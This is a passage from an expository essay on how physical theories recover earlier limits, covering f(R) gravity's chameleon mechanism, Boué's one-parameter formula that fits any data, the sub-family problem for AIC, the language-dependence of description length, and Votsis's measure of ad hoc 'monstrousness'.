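The layer is this thin only if f_R in the surrounding galaxy is smaller than 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹. This condition is easy to meet because f_R falls steeply with density. For n = 1, it allows |f_R0| up to 0.04. But this assumes that the Milky Way is massive enough to keep out the stronger field of intergalactic space. Hu and Sawicki estimated that an isolated galaxy like ours can do so only if |f_R0| is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and said that simulations would have to confirm the figure. So agreement in the solar system depends on the galaxy's outer halo as well as on the function.

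### What follows from the equations and what from the function

Hu and Sawicki did not add a term to suppress the extra force near the sun. This part of the correspondence with general relativity is structural, because once f is given, the field equations determine the field's existence and strength, the relation between its range and f″, and the thin contributing layer. The limit of 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ on the field near the sun also holds for any f.

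The shape of f at high curvature is inserted to match general relativity in the solar system. The function has to level off, and f″ has to be positive and shrink quickly as the curvature grows. Nothing else in the theory requires these properties, and more than one function has them. Starobinsky (2007), in *Disappearing cosmological constant in f(R) gravity*, proposed models that also pass cosmological and solar-system tests and have a cosmological constant that is zero in flat spacetime but appears in curved spacetime. General relativity needed much less input from its predecessor, since only the strength of gravity was taken from Newton's law.

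### Replacing the function with 1/R

An examiner can test how much the function matters by substituting a simpler one. Physicists had earlier tried to explain cosmic acceleration with f(R) = −μ⁴/R, where μ² is about as small as the cosmological constant. This function also has the right limit on paper, because μ⁴/R is negligible compared with R wherever the curvature is high.

Erickcek, Smith and Kamionkowski, in *Solar System tests do rule out 1/R gravity*, calculated what happens around the sun. They found

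R = √3·μ²(1 − GM/r)

outside it, and a curvature of about μ² even inside. The curvature never becomes high, so the extra term never becomes negligible. Slow bodies still move as Newton's law requires, but γ is ½. The measured value they cite is 1 + (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵, more than 20,000 standard errors away. Starlight passing the sun would bend by only three-quarters of the angle that general relativity predicts.

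The 1/R theory therefore passes the Newtonian limit and fails the relativistic one. It also fails Hu and Sawicki's first requirement, because its f″ is negative, and their fourth, because it does not return to general relativity as μ goes to zero. Erickcek and colleagues explain that adding the 1/R term introduces the extra field, which remains however small μ becomes.

The function that passes is surprisingly similar to the one that fails. At high curvature and with n = 1, Hu and Sawicki's f is a constant plus a 1/R term of the opposite sign. Without the constant, this 1/R term can accelerate the expansion, but the universe later becomes unstable. The constant alone is standard cosmology, which passes every limit. So the constant makes the theory agree with the observed expansion, and the sign of the 1/R term allows the chameleon mechanism to work.

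Some physicists had argued that 1/R gravity passes solar system tests because the usual solution for empty space around a mass also satisfies its equations. Erickcek and colleagues reply that zero electric field is likewise a valid solution for the empty space around a charged ball, but it is the wrong one, because the charge inside determines the field outside. Exirifard (2008), in *Solar system tests do not rule out 1/R gravity*, objects that Erickcek and colleagues assume the curvature is smooth at the sun's surface. That assumption seems right, because the equations contain second derivatives of 1/R², and a jump in R would create an infinite term with no matter to balance it. Shao, in *An alternative explanation of the conflict between 1/R gravity and solar system tests*, avoids the conflict by treating 1/R as a small correction from the start, but acknowledges that this removes the extra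 field and so gives a different theory.

Chiba, Smith and Erickcek, in *Solar System constraints to general f(R) gravity*, list the conditions under which any f(R) theory gives γ = ½. *The γ = 1/2 Problem* (2026) traces this result to a field whose range is long compared with distances in the solar system. Hu and Sawicki's field has such a range near the sun, but the result doesn't apply to it. Chiba and colleagues treat the field as a small disturbance of its background value, and that approximation fails in exactly the cases where only a thin layer contributes.

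### Less and less room for f_R0

Researchers have looked for the extra force mainly in how matter clusters, because they can learn little about it from the expansion. *Implications of f(R) gravity on late-time cosmic structure growth* (2025) fitted the model to supernova distances and found an expansion practically identical to standard cosmology's. *Euclid preparation. Review of forecast constraints on dark energy and modified gravity* (2025) cites an upper limit on |f_R0| of 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ from the microwave background, galaxy surveys and supernovae. According to *Forecasting the Constraint on the Hu-Sawicki f(R) Modified Gravity* (2025), combining recent gravitational lensing surveys with other data can lower the limit to between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

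Gonzalez, Niz and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Scale-Dependent Modified Gravity with DESI DR1*, used the clustering of galaxies measured by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. They found no departure from general relativity and set an upper limit of 2.60 × 10⁻⁵ at 95 per cent confidence, which means the force can reach no further than 17.8 megaparsecs, or 58 million light-years. Including smaller scales lowers the limit to 1.69 × 10⁻⁵, provided the chameleon mechanism does not distort the result there. When they let the exponent n vary, they obtained 1.41 ± 0.52, which is compatible with 1, but this value means little because nobody has detected the force.

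A much tighter limit comes from the shapes of galaxies. In a small, isolated galaxy, the extra force would pull on the gas but not on the stars, which are dense enough to suppress it. The gas would shift relative to the stars, and the disk of stars would bend into a shallow U. Desmond and Ferreira (2020), in *Galaxy morphology rules out astrophysically relevant Hu-Sawicki f(R) gravity*, looked for the shift in 15,634 galaxies and for the bend in 4,149. They found neither, and concluded that |f_R0| is below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ at one standard deviation and 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ at two. The latter limit is about 900 times lower than the one from DESI.

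Desmond and Ferreira's result depends on how they selected the galaxies. Earlier versions of the analysis had favored an extra force, but fewer than ten extreme galaxies produced that preference, and it disappeared under stricter selection. The method did recover artificial signals that they had added to simulated data, which supports it. The DESI limit is weaker but does not depend on the internal structure of galaxies.

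As |f_R0| shrinks, the theory's predictions approach those of general relativity. Del Popolo (2026), in *Shear, vorticity, and f(R) theories*, calculated how galaxy clusters form, in particular when they reach turnaround, the moment a region of matter stops expanding and begins to collapse. The table gives the differences he found from general relativity, along with the range of the force, calculated from Desmond and Ferreira's formula.

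| \|f_R0\| | Range of the force (megaparsecs) | Difference in density at turnaround | Difference in radius at turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 32 | more than 20% | 6.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | about 10% | 3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 | about 0 | about 0 |

Observations already exclude the case in the top row. Astronomers can measure the turnaround radius only to about 20 per cent, which is too imprecise to detect even the largest of these differences. Del Popolo expects counts of distant clusters to be a better test.

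A similar loss occurs in other f(R) theories. *Cosmological and Solar-System Tests of f(R) Modified Gravity* (2010) examined "designer" models, in which physicists choose an expansion history for the universe and then calculate the f that produces it. The only models that passed the solar-system test agreed with standard cosmology to better than one part in a million.

A measurement that agrees with general relativity cannot refute a theory that contains general relativity as a limiting case. It can only lower the upper limit on |f_R0|. How much this counts against the theory depends on the prior, as it did for the exponent fitted to Mercury's orbit. Gonzalez and colleagues spread their prior evenly from 0 to 10⁻⁴. If the probability after the measurement falls off like half of a bell curve, their limit gives a Bayes factor of about 6 for general relativity. A prior spread evenly over the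 powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ already has 90 per cent of its probability below that limit, so the factor is only about 1.1. The measurement barely counts against the theory for someone who expects a tiny |f_R0| from the start, but that person gives up nearly all the predictions that distinguish the theory from general relativity.

### A contrived law or a useful test family

The switch in the theory's formula is one reason to call it contrived, and the source of its cosmic acceleration is another. *No-Go Theorems for Generalized Chameleon Field Theories* (Wang, Hui and Khoury, 2012) examines a broad class of chameleon theories that includes f(R). If such a theory suppresses the extra force in the Milky Way, the factor by which the field rescales distances can have changed by only about one part in a million since the acceleration began. To cause the acceleration, the factor would have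 had to change by an amount comparable to its own size. The acceleration must therefore come from some form of dark energy, and "the modification of gravity has nothing to do with the acceleration phenomenon". In Hu and Sawicki's theory, the dark energy is the constant value of f at high curvature, which they included to match standard cosmology.

Wang, Hui and Khoury also show that the range of the force today can be at most about one megaparsec, well below the 17.8 megaparsecs that DESI allows. Faulkner, Tegmark and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion before Hu and Sawicki wrote, in *Constraining f(R) Gravity as a Scalar Tensor Theory* (2006). They found that a heavy field or the chameleon effect can make an f(R) theory pass solar system tests, but that either probably makes its acceleration resemble a cosmological constant's. Hu and Sawicki objected that those models reintroduce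 the cosmological constant as a fixed part of f, but their own function avoids this only at curvatures that the universe never reaches.

The theory therefore has little to recommend it as a proposed law of nature. Desmond and Ferreira conclude that the n = 1 model can have no relevance to astrophysics or cosmology. But Hu and Sawicki introduced their functions mainly to learn how far gravity could differ from general relativity across the universe and still pass every local test. Their third requirement, a wide range of adjustable behaviour, makes sense for a family of test models, though it would be odd in a proposed law. The no-go theorem undermines the stronger claim in their abstract, that the models accelerate the expansion "without a cosmological constant".

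The models have worked well as test cases. The Euclid review uses them to forecast how precisely the space telescope can test gravity. Gonzalez and colleagues used the same function to limit the range of a force that other theories might also predict. *Probing gravity with non-linear clustering in redshift space* (2025) calls f(R) gravity "a valuable framework" despite the tight limits, and runs its analysis with |f_R0| = 10⁻⁵, which it says conflicts slightly with local measurements. If Desmond and Ferreira are right, that value is more than 350 times too large. It is still a reasonable choice for checking whether a method can detect an extra force, because a smaller value might produce no detectable effect.

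## A one-parameter formula that fits any data, and other ways to lower the score

Hu and Sawicki listed the limits they designed their function to pass. An author who cares more about the score than about the theory can be less open, and rewrite a theory to have fewer constants or a shorter description without changing its content. The extreme case is a formula that fits any data set with a single constant.

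### Four measurements in one constant

In *One parameter is always enough* (2018), Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester published a one-parameter formula that fits any data and used it to draw an elephant. According to Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018), he called the formula "not novel mathematically", and it works only if the constant is extremely precise. In the physics forum discussion *You can overfit anything with just one parameter*, BWV gives the formula as sin²(2ᵏ·arcsin√θ), where k is a whole number and θ has hundreds of decimal places.

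Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, presents a version whose accuracy the user can set:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ)·arcsin√α).

Here x is the position of a measurement in the list, counting from 0. τ controls how many binary digits the formula reproduces for each measurement, and α is the constant to be fitted. By changing only α, Boué reproduces drawings of animals, small colour pictures made up of 3,072 numbers each, and a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

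The method is easier to follow in the simpler formula that Boué builds first, which multiplies α by 2^(xτ) and drops the whole-number part of the result. Multiplying a binary fraction by 2 moves its digits one place to the left, as multiplying by 10 does in decimal. Multiplying by 2⁸ therefore moves the first eight digits in front of the point. Dropping the whole number removes those digits and leaves the next eight at the start of the fraction.

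Four of Rubens and Kurlbaum's rock-salt readings serve as an example. Dividing them by 200 turns them into fractions, and the table gives the first eight binary digits of each.

| Temperature | Reading (mm) | Reading ÷ 200 | Binary digits | Recovered (mm) | Planck's law (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 °C | 31.0 | 0.155 | 00100111 | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| 500 °C | 64.5 | 0.3225 | 01010010 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
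| 1000 °C | 132 | 0.66 | 10101000 | 132.0 | 132 |
| 1500 °C | 196.8 | 0.984 | 11111011 | 196.3 | 200 |

The 32 digits, written one after another, form a single binary fraction, which is 0.1536050428 in decimal, rounded up at the tenth place. Multiplying this by 200 gives 30.7 mm, the first reading. Multiplying it by 256 gives 39.32289…, and 200 times the part after the decimal point is 64.6 mm, the second reading. Repeating the second step twice, each time starting from the latest part after the decimal point, gives the other two readings.

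The sine in the published formula does the same job less visibly. If arcsin√α is written as a fraction of a full turn, each doubling moves the binary digits of that fraction one place to the left, and whole turns don't change the sine. Boué first has to convert the readings to angles, and converting back can enlarge the errors by a factor of up to 2π, so the same accuracy takes three more binary digits per reading. Boué calls this step "makeup" because it replaces an obvious decoder with a smooth, respectable-looking function.

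Counting constants favors the encoding formula over Planck's law. With the 3 mm error assumed earlier, the four readings give χ² = 1.2 for Planck's law, which has two constants, and 0.03 for the encoding formula, which has one. AIC is therefore 5.2 for Planck's law and 2.0 for the encoding formula, and BIC is 4.0 and 1.4. The encoding formula would score better on both even if τ were counted as a second constant.

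Yet the formula uses only a reading's position in the list, not the temperature. It gives 92 mm halfway between the first two positions, although the readings there are 31 and 64.5 mm. It gives 65 mm at the fifth position, where a still hotter body would come. Boué shows the same failure with the S&P 500 share index. A constant of about 230 decimal digits reproduces 95 daily values, but the formula produces random numbers from the 96th day on.

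An author could use this trick to pass a limit if the examiner only checks the limit numerically. Testing a theory against Newton's law at 50 low speeds adds 50 numbers to the list, which at eight binary digits each require about 120 more decimal digits in α. An algebraic check would expose the trick, because the function swings over its whole range between the tested speeds and approaches no limit. Ablation also exposes it, because replacing the third group of digits with zeros changes the third reading from 132 mm to 0.8 mm and the second by half a millimetre, but leaves the other two practically unchanged.

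### What the digits cost

Description length includes every digit. Eight binary digits are 5.5 nats, so the four readings take 22.2 nats no matter how the author arranges them. The rule Desmond uses for constants keeps only the digits that the measurement errors justify, and gives 18.4 nats for the same α.

With so few readings, that is not enough to expose the encoding, because a short list of numbers takes about as long to write down as the law. The plainer formula totals about 34 nats once its symbols are included. Planck's law also totals about 34 nats, if one states its two constants to about 3 per cent.

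The difference appears as the list grows. For 1,000 readings, the constant in Boué's formula needs 8,000 binary digits, or about 2,400 decimal ones, which is 5,545 nats. More readings also justify stating Planck's constants more precisely, but the length of each grows only as half the logarithm of the number of readings. Going from four readings to 1,000 adds about 5.5 nats to Planck's two constants together, as much as Boué's formula needs for each reading. *spfit*, a program that applies Boué's method in the statistics language R, fits the rise of carbon dioxide in the air with one constant. It prints the constant's first 30 digits and the number of digits left out, 1,661.

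Boué concludes that his formula casts doubt on parameter counting and supports methods such as minimum description length. He also asks to what extent the millions of constants in a neural network merely store its training data, a question that counting them cannot answer either.

### Declaring a fitted value part of the theory

After fitting α, the author can reduce the number of adjustable constants to zero by declaring 0.1536050428 a fixed part of the theory, like the 2 in the inverse-square law.

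The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober described this move in 1994 and named it the sub-family problem. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, explain it with polynomials. The family of all cubic curves has four adjustable constants, and a statistician who fits it to data obtains one particular cubic. That cubic can be treated as a family with one member and no adjustable constants. It fits the data equally well but avoids the penalty for four constants. Since the same move is possible with any family, AIC would always choose the formula that fits best, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

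Hall's exponent shows how much such a declaration can change the comparison between theories. Suppose he had announced 2.0000001574 as an exact law of nature. His theory would then have predicted only one value for Mercury, 42.35 arcseconds a century. The probability density at the measured 41.6 would be 0.19 under his theory and 0.16 under general relativity. The Bayes factor in favor of general relativity would fall from 28.6 to 0.87, although neither the formula nor the measurement had changed.

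Forster and Sober answer that AIC can be right on average and still be known to be wrong in a particular case. They compare it to weighing an object on a kitchen scale, then tossing a coin and adding 10 kg for heads or subtracting 10 kg for tails. The result is correct on average, but anyone who has seen the coin land heads knows that a result of 17 kg is too high. Forster and Sober call such an estimate epistemically biased.

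To show that AIC has this fault in the sub-family case, they treat hypotheses as points in a space where those closer to the truth predict better. Part of AIC's error is the product of the lengths of two arrows and the cosine of the angle between them. Both arrows start at the truth. One ends at the formula that fits the data best, and the other at the most accurate member of the family under examination. If someone built a small family around the data, the arrows end at almost the same place, the cosine is close to 1, and AIC overestimates how well the family will predict.

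Fatollahi and Alishahi accept most of this but object that the argument about the two arrows would also make general relativity's good score suspect, since that theory also had nothing to adjust and came close to the measured value for Mercury. They point out that a very good score is evidence that a theory is near the truth, which would make one of the arrows short and the error small. This evidence is worthless only if the author built the theory to get the score.

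Their simulation supports the distinction. They generated ten million sets of 100 points from a known polynomial, fitted a cubic to each set, and treated every fitted cubic as a theory without constants. On average this overstated predictive accuracy by 4.0 nats, one for each constant left out of the count. They then took a single formula, chosen in advance to be close to the true polynomial, and looked only at the sets where the fitted cubic was near that formula. In those sets the fixed formula beat the cubic family by 3.2 nats on average, and only 0.4 of that was error.

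From this they derive the independent motivation requirement, which says that weighing simplicity against fit is reliable only if one had a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each candidate. For a theory with fixed constants, that means a reason other than the data for choosing those values. The rule also forbids adding candidates without limit. If every possible cubic were compared as a separate theory, the one that fits best would win again. Under the rule, data used in building a theory can still support it, but more weakly.

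### An examiner who has only the formula

The rule depends on how the author arrived at the theory. Fatollahi and Alishahi consider the objection that if two identical formulas are scored on identical data, their history can't make one better than the other. They reply that the history shows how far to trust the score. That seems right, but it only helps someone who knows the history. An exponent looks the same whether Hall fitted it to Mercury or somebody derived it before looking at Mercury.

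An inserted limit can even satisfy the rule as worded. The exponent 4 in the kinetic-energy switch came from requiring agreement with Newton's law, which physicists had established long before anyone collected the current data. An examiner who objects to the exponent has to treat that law as part of the data. AIC's penalty would still be the wrong remedy, because it corrects for a constant's ability to fit random errors, and an exact limit contains no random errors.

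New measurements are more useful to this examiner than the rule. Fatollahi and Alishahi agree that AIC is an unbiased estimate for any fixed formula, whatever its origin, as long as the data played no part in choosing it. New measurements meet that condition, so someone who can make them does not need to know the formula's history. In Hall's case, the orbits of Venus and the earth provided the independent data. But the new measurements have to lie outside the limit, because an inserted term gives the right values inside it.

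Sometimes a researcher can tell from a constant's digits where it came from. In the benchmark that Desmond used to compare search programs, ESR found the formula y = θ₁·θ₀^(x²) with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. He recognised these as 1/√e and 1/√(2π), the constants of the standard bell curve. With the exact values, the mean squared error fell to 3 × 10⁻³³, effectively zero.

Four matching digits would have been weak evidence, since someone who searches long enough can find a combination of e, π and small whole numbers that matches almost any four digits. By Desmond's counting rule, the expression 1/√(2π) has a description length of 8.7 nats, while four decimal digits take 9.2, so the expression is only 0.5 nats shorter. But the tiny remaining error implies that the expression matches about 16 digits, which makes it 28 nats shorter than the digits themselves.

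An examiner learns less from failing to recognise a constant than from recognising one. Nobody in October 1900 could have given a reason for the 1 in the denominator of Planck's law, but Planck gave a reason two months later.

### A switch with a symbol of its own

The sub-family move doesn't reduce description length, because the description must include the constant's digits whether or not the author calls the constant adjustable. But an author who chooses the permitted symbols can shorten any formula, as the kinetic-energy switch showed.

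A switching function with 12 nodes takes 12 ln n nats to write out in a language with n kinds of symbol. If the author adds the entire switch to the language as one new symbol, it takes ln(n + 1) nats. The last column of the table includes the nats needed to send the new symbol's definition with the theory.

| Kinds of symbol | Written out (nats) | Named, definition free (nats) | Named, definition charged (nats) |
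|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.5 | 1.9 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 2.4 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 35.9 | 3.0 | 39.0 |

A longer list adds about 0.1 nats to the description length of every other symbol when n is 10, which is small compared with a saving of 25 nats.

Authors can also shorten the description of a switch unintentionally, by taking their language from earlier theories. Desmond's rule gives sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) the same length, although physicists often add sines and hardly ever nest them. He and his colleagues therefore built an alternative that learns which combinations of symbols are common in a set of published formulas and gives those combinations shorter descriptions.

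They tried it on inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first instant. A field φ with potential energy V(φ) is supposed to have driven the expansion, and V can be tested against effectively three measured numbers. Under the ordinary rule, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) had the shortest description, though Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particles. Training on a catalogue of published inflation theories changed the winner to θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²) with one list of permitted operations and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another, although the three measurements stayed the same.

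Guimerà and Sales-Pardo likewise base the penalty for each operation on its frequency in a collection of formulas. They call the choice arbitrary "in a sense", but explicit, so that others can examine it. Both methods make sense for finding plausible formulas, but they have a drawback for detecting inserted terms. If the collection contains many blended formulas, such as MOND's interpolating functions, the next switch will get a small penalty because earlier authors also used one.

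### How much the language can matter

Mathematicians have proved a limit on the effect of the language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that makes a given computer print x and stop. The computer has to be universal, meaning that with a suitable interpreter it can run programs written for any other computer. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found the invariance theorem in the 1960s. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that

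|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof starts with the shortest program that prints x on V. Adding an interpreter that lets U run programs written for V to the front of this program makes it print x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, and it doesn't depend on x because neither interpreter does.

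For a string of a billion digits, c is negligible, which is why the theorem is useful in mathematics, but a physical theory may be only 20 symbols long, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that. A change of language can lengthen one theory by c and shorten another by c, so the difference between their lengths can change by as much as 2c.

The differences found so far are small by this standard. General relativity led Hall's fitted exponent by 3.4 nats, and the shortest formula for the expansion of the universe beat the Friedmann equation by 7.1. Giving the 12-node switch its own symbol saves 25 nats when n is 10, and takes only one extra line in the list of symbols. An author can always design a language in which a chosen theory is a single symbol. The theorem still holds for that language, but its constant is at least about as large as the theory's original length.

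Collecting more data removes the problem only if the theories make different predictions. The difference in misfit then grows until it eventually outweighs the difference in formula length, and the choice of language stops mattering. If a patched theory and a derived one agree on everything that anyone can measure, their misfits stay equal, and which one scores better depends on the language however many observations there are.

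The codes that physicists use lack even the theorem's protection. Desmond's code writes a formula as a sequence of symbols and has no way to define a new symbol and reuse it, so it is not a universal language. If the code has no symbol for the tangent, a formula that contains tan(x) five times needs a sine, a cosine and a division sign each time. The difference in description length between two such codes with different sets of symbols can grow without limit as formulas get longer.

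### Rules to settle before scoring

Fixing the list of symbols before anyone proposes a theory stops an author from adding a switch afterwards. But somebody still has to choose the list, and it can be hard to see what it leaves out or what it supplies without counting. ESR's best formula for the galaxy data had a kink because of an absolute value, which was not among the permitted operations and was evidently built into the power operator at no extra description length. An examiner can reduce the risk by scoring the theories in several reasonable languages and trusting only a ranking that holds in all of them. A ranking that rests on a lead of a few nats usually will not hold in every language.

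Including the length of definitions in the score is a better safeguard, because the score then depends on how often a theory uses a term. Suppose again that n is 10 and the switch has 12 nodes. If a theory uses the switch once, writing it out adds 27.6 nats and defining and naming it adds 30.0, so naming it saves nothing. With two uses, the totals are 55.3 nats written out and 32.4 with a definition. With three, they are 82.9 and 34.8. Defining relativity's γ would lower the score in this way, since γ appears in the formulas for energy, momentum and the slowing of clocks, but defining a switch that serves one limit would not. The score therefore favors the kind of term that a structural correspondence relies on.

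However, there has to be a limit to which definitions count toward a theory's description length. The exponential function, mass and curvature all have definitions too, and a theorist could insist on counting each one. Definitions that both theories use cancel out in a comparison, so the problem is small for closely related theories, such as general relativity and an f(R) theory. It is serious for general relativity and Newton's law, because the curvature of spacetime needs a much longer definition than force.

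Penalizing precision stops Boué's formula from scoring well, but the size of the penalty depends on how the author writes the constant. Hall's exponent can appear as a single number, 2.0000001574, or as 2 + ε with ε = 0.0000001574. If the uncertainty in Mercury's advance is 2 arcseconds a century, Desmond's rule assigns 18.9 nats to the single number but only 2.5 to ε, because ε is far smaller and needs fewer digits. The 2 and the plus sign add about 5 nats, so splitting the exponent lowers the total by roughly 11.

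The lower score is fair in this case, because Newton's law gave astronomers a reason to single out the 2 long before Hall. But the rule would lower the score just as much for an author who split a constant at a convenient round number for no reason. The rule also penalizes an exponent like the 4 in the kinetic-energy switch only slightly. A whole number needs no decimal places, so apart from its symbol the 4 adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats.

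## Votsis's measure of how loosely a theory's parts are connected

Parameter counts and description length both depend on how an author writes the theory down. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, proposes scoring what a theory claims about the world instead. He had automated science in mind, since a machine cannot follow scientists' usual advice to avoid ad hoc hypotheses until someone defines exactly what it should avoid.

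### What makes a hypothesis ad hoc

In ordinary English, something is ad hoc if it was made for one particular purpose. Karl Popper called an explanation ad hoc if nobody can test it independently, meaning its only testable consequence is the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. The hypothesis that Neptune exists is not ad hoc by this definition, because it explained the irregular orbit of Uranus and also implied small disturbances in the orbits of other planets.

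Votsis shows how easily a bad hypothesis can pass Popper's test. Suppose someone explains thunderbolts by saying that Zeus exists, is sometimes angry, and lights up the sky whenever he is, and then adds the unrelated claim that freely falling bodies near the earth's surface accelerate at about 9.81 m/s². The combined hypothesis has a true, testable consequence besides thunderbolts, so by Popper's definition it is no longer ad hoc, even though the part about Zeus is no better than before. The kinetic-energy formula with a switch in it passes for a similar reason, because it makes predictions about fast bodies that have nothing to do with Newton's limit.

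Elie Zahar called a theory ad hoc if it has no novel consequences compared with its predecessor. For Zahar, a consequence is novel if the scientists who built the theory were not trying to explain it. Votsis objects that two scientists might build the same theory independently, with only one of them trying to explain a certain phenomenon. The theory would then be both ad hoc and not ad hoc. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) lists two further senses that Zahar distinguished. A hypothesis may also be ad hoc because nobody has verified its novel predictions, or because it does not fit the spirit of its research programme. Jarrett Leplin's definition concerns the theory more than the added hypothesis. For him, an ad hoc hypothesis lacks support and covers up deep problems in a theory that needs substantial revision.

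Popper's main example was the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, the hypothesis that bodies shrink along their direction of motion through the ether. Physicists had introduced it to explain why Michelson and Morley could not detect that motion. According to Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that the contraction had other testable consequences. He concluded that an ad hoc hypothesis may make independent predictions, but that no evidence yet supports them. By his definition, the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc until astronomers found the planet.

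Votsis doubts that anyone can settle the definition of "ad hoc", because people's intuitions about it conflict. Some philosophers reserve the term for bad revisions of a theory, while Grünbaum allowed harmless ones. The historian Gerald Holton found that scientists described some ad hoc hypotheses as "natural" or "elegant" and others as "contrived" or "ugly". Votsis therefore drops the term and defines one feature he considers always undesirable. He calls it monstrousness, after the monster in *Frankenstein*, because a monstrous hypothesis has parts that do not belong together.

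### When two parts are disjointed

The idea is that two parts of a theory are disjointed if evidence for one is no evidence for the other. To check this, one takes each consequence of the first part together with each consequence of the second. The parts are disjointed if every such pair meets three conditions:

1. The two consequences do not both imply some further claim that is true or partly true.
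2. The truth of one does not change the probability of the other.
3. The two together do not imply a basic fact that neither implies alone.

If a pair fails the first condition, evidence for the shared claim supports something in both parts. The second condition is the usual definition of independence, P(α|β) = P(α), where α and β are the two consequences. Votsis applies it to every pair of consequences because two parts can be independent as wholes even though they share a component.

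The third condition covers indirect connections. Two causes may be independent of each other but produce a certain effect only when they act together. Observing that effect is then evidence that both are present.

Without further restrictions, no two claims would be disjointed, because any claims A and B both imply "A or B" and together imply "A and B". Votsis excludes "A or B" by counting only relevant consequences. A consequence is irrelevant if replacing some component of it with any other claim would leave the inference valid. He excludes "A and B" by limiting the third condition to basic facts, which cannot be divided into smaller ones.

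The monstrousness of a theory is then the ratio

m = (number of disjointed pairs)/(number of all pairs),

where both numbers are totals over every way of dividing the theory's content between two parts. The score is 0 if every pair is connected and 1 if none is.

### Scoring a core law with a limit attached

An invented theory with three basic claims shows how the counting works. Two of the claims, f₁ and f₂, come from the theory's core law and give the energy of a body at two high speeds. The third, n, is an attached term that gives the Newtonian energy of a slow body. By assumption, f₁ and f₂ make each other more probable, and n has no connection with either.

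There are three ways to divide these claims between two parts. In each, one part contains two claims and so has three consequences, namely each claim separately and both together.

| Division | Pairs of consequences | Disjointed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ \| n | f₁ with n; f₂ with n; (f₁ and f₂) with n | 3 |
| f₁ and n \| f₂ | f₁ with f₂; n with f₂; (f₁ and n) with f₂ | 1 |
| f₂ and n \| f₁ | f₂ with f₁; n with f₁; (f₂ and n) with f₁ | 1 |

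Five of the nine pairs are disjointed, so m is 0.56. In special relativity, all three claims follow from γ and support one another, which gives a score of 0.

The score falls quickly as the core grows, so the same patch hardly affects the score of a large theory. A core of three connected claims plus one unconnected limit claim has 19 disjointed pairs out of 55, a score of 0.35. With a core of five the score is 0.16, and with a core of ten it is 0.03. An examiner looking for an inserted limit would learn more from a list of the disjointed pairs, because one side of each of these pairs is n alone.

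A switching function can connect two pieces of a theory under the third condition only if the basic fact they jointly imply is true, because Votsis counts only true basic facts. In the kinetic-energy formula with v₀ = c/10 and G = mc², the Newtonian piece and the high-speed law together imply an energy at the speed v₀, which neither implies alone. The formula gives 0.50mc² at that speed, about a hundred times the relativistic value of 0.0050mc², so the two pieces remain disjointed. MOND's interpolating functions give roughly the right accelerations between their two limits, so the third condition would connect those limits. The ablation test gave the same results in both cases.

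### Swans, and probabilities nobody knows

Votsis compares his measure with minimum description length. The two measures agree about the hypothesis that one object is a white swan and another is a white dwarf. Its parts are unrelated, so it is monstrous by Votsis's measure, and its description is presumably no shorter than the two facts stated separately.

Description length and Votsis's measure give different results for a long list that says of each observed swan that it is white. The list is as long as the data, so it scores worse on description length than "all observed swans are white". But its entries are not disjointed, since any two of them together imply, for example, that there are at least two white swans. If the general statement includes a clause saying that there are no other observed swans, it has the same content as the list, and Votsis's measure gives both the same score.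 Votsis notes that this contrast assumes description length is taken at face value.

Votsis's measure would therefore miss the kind of cheating that description length detects best. A table of correct energies at a thousand speeds contains the same claims as relativity about those speeds, so it would score no worse than relativity. But if a theory joins two unrelated laws with a short switch, the switch adds little to the description length, while the theory's parts may still be disjointed even in a short formulation.

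The probabilities in the second condition are objective, meaning that they are the true frequencies or tendencies of events in the world, not anyone's degree of belief. Votsis considers this a strength because the facts determine the score, whereas description length favors the shorter hypothesis whatever the facts are. Because the probabilities are objective, Planck's formula also had the same monstrousness in October 1900 as in December, although nobody could have calculated it in October.

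Votsis admits that the measure is impracticable because scientists have only limited access to objective probabilities. He suggests examining the logical relations between a theory's parts instead, since one can often tell whether two parts are logically independent and whether together they imply some new basic fact. He expects this to provide hints rather than a full score. He also concedes that the ratio counts a very weak dependence between two claims as much as a very strong one.

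### Where to cut a theory

Votsis requires that the score not depend on how people divide the theory. He argues that they can divide the same content however they like, so a particular division reveals nothing about the world. His ratio meets this requirement because it covers all possible divisions.

He does not discuss ablation, but his requirement points to a weakness in it. An ablation test removes a term, and a physicist can write the same law with different terms. The relativistic kinetic energy, for instance, is also

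T = ½mv² + R(v), where R(v) = (γ − 1)mc² − ½mv².

Deleting ½mv² leaves a slow body with almost no kinetic energy, so the Newtonian limit fails. At 0.9999c the energy falls by less than 1 per cent, from 69.7mc² to 69.2mc². A tester with rough measurements of very slow and very fast bodies would conclude that someone had added ½mv² to pass the limit. The tester would correct this mistake by measuring at 0.9c, where the energy falls from 1.29mc² to 0.89mc².

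Rewriting can also hide an insertion. With v₀ = c/10, G = mc² and w = (v/v₀)⁴, the formula with the switch becomes

T = (½mv² + wmc²)/(1 + w).

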